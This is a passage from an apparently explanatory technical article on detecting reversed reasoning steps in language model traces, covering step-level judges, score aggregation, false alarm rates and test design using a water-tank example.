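Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and changed only the supposedly correct answer. When they replaced it with a faulty solution's own wrong answer, seven models flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions. Their flag rate was then 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. When the models were given a wrong answer that conflicted with a sound solution, flags rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a sound step before the conclusion. This evidence is much stronger than the result on hidden errors because it compares verdicts on the same solutions.

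The step judge should therefore not see the reference conclusion, and a separate judge should compare the conclusions. Developers also need to verify their references. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had wrong or physically unsound reference answers.

### Letting the worst step decide

The table applies the design to three traces about the tank. The third, introduced above, wrongly calls 10 minutes "earlier" than 8 but still concludes that the tank is empty.

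| Reference claim | Reversal | Paraphrase | Reversed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holds 40 litres | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 2. Loses 5 litres a minute | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 3. Empties in 8 minutes | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 4. Alarm after 10 minutes | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 5. 10 is later than 8 | Agrees | Agrees | Contradicts |
| 6. Empty at the alarm | Contradicts | Agrees | Agrees |
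| Verdict | Flag | Pass | Flag |

An average would give both faulty traces a score of 5/6 (0.83), and the same error would lower the score even less in a longer trace. Yu and colleagues instead flag an answer if any one claim fails.

False alarms add up across steps under this rule. If errors are independent, keeping the chance of a false alarm in a 20-step trace to at most 7% requires a per-step rate of at most 1 − 0.93^(1/20), or about 0.36%. Developers should therefore set the cutoff using whole traces.

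The rate of false alarms depends on the judge's quality. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the solutions one step at a time and counted any flagged step as a flag for the whole solution, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. The models also couldn't see later steps, so the test doesn't measure only how false alarms accumulate.

Research on choosing the best of several solutions offers limited guidance on how to combine step scores, because equal accuracy on final answers doesn't show that two rules are equally good at finding a reversed step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found that multiplying the step scores, averaging them or taking the lowest worked about equally well. But *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) shows that final answers can hide differences between such rules. Using the same step scores, the product and the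 geometric mean (the product's nth root for n steps) chose different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, yet produced almost the same number of correct answers, 372 and 369.

Multiplying the step scores also penalises longer chains of reasoning. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.89 for 6 steps and 0.67 for 20, while the lowest score is 0.98 in both cases.

### Testing the check on traces

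The test should start with real traces from the model the check will monitor. Experts should mark whether each conclusion is correct and, separately, identify the first false step. Finding that step is hard. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and language models review solutions independently. They agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of cases, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. Developers should plan a further review to settle disagreements.

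Real reversals may be rare, so developers will probably have to create more by editing correct traces. They should report results for real and edited reversals separately, because the edited ones may be easier to detect. The edits should cover every kind of reversal, including negations, changed quantities and weakened obligations, and appear early, in the middle and at the end of traces. Some edited traces should continue as if the reversed step were true. If the tank trace calls 10 minutes "earlier" and concludes that the tank is not empty, the conclusion fits the false step, so a test for internal conflicts might find nothing.

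Each reversal needs a faithful version with the same word overlap, as in the 2 × 2 design, so that a check that measures only word overlap can't tell them apart. In the tank example, adding "not" before "empty" reverses the conclusion and gives a token Jaccard of 0.96. Adding "already" there instead gives the same overlap without changing the conclusion. In the low-overlap pair, changing "Nothing remains" to "Water remains" reverses the paraphrase but leaves its overlap at 0.22.

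People who haven't seen the check's prompts or training examples should write the final test items, because Frias's repairs failed on separately written texts. Several human authors would provide a stricter test than the separate language model session Frias used.

Developers should then set a false alarm rate and report how many reversals of each kind the check catches at that rate. For a 1% rate, they could score 1,000 correct traces, set the cutoff so that the check flags 10 of them, and then confirm the rate on new traces. The correct traces should include heavily reworded ones. A judge that answers only yes or no has no cutoff to adjust, so developers should have it give a confidence score or run it several times on each pair.

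Detection rates should be reported separately for each kind of reversal, because a single average could hide that a check catches every change involving "not" but misses every changed dose. Each kind also needs enough test examples. If a check catches 8 of 10 reversals, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

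Testing each stage separately shows where errors arise. Suppose the splitter preserves 98% of reversals, the pairing stage finds the right reference claim for 97% of those, and the judge catches 85% of the reversals it receives. The whole check then catches 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.85, or about 81%, of reversals. Developers can also swap the reference conclusion for a wrong one, as Yeadon and colleagues did. This should change the verdict on the conclusion without affecting the verdicts on earlier steps.

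### How often is a flag right?

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if reversals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain a reversal, and the check catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 7%. It correctly flags 80 outputs and wrongly flags 693 of the other 9,900, so only about 10% of its 773 flags are correct.

The 7% is the false positive rate that Sinha reported for an LLM judge, while the 80% is only an illustration. With 80% detection, lowering the false positive rate has a large effect:

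| False positive rate | Reversals caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 80 | 693 | 10% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common reversals are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were reversed, the 7% check would catch 800 and raise 630 false alarms, so 56% of its flags would be right. The same check would look better on a test set that is half reversals, where 92% of its flags would be right.

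A second check on the flagged outputs can remove false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would leave 64 real reversals and about 49 false alarms, so 57% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two checks together would catch only 64% of the reversals. Running the same judge twice would probably help less, since it may repeat its mistakes.

### What similarity scores are still good for

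Besides pairing claims, similarity scores can find outputs that are off topic or answer a different question, as Sinha's check did with swapped answers. They can also help find near-duplicates for a person or a judge to compare. Frias suggests using cosine checks only for decisions about surface wording.

Similarity can also group ordinary answers fairly well. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), embedding-based groupings agreed with human ones 79% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% to 89% for entailment-based methods. This result may not carry over to reversals, because ordinary answers often differ in more than a "not". A low similarity score can be a reason to review an output, but a high one isn't enough to approve it.
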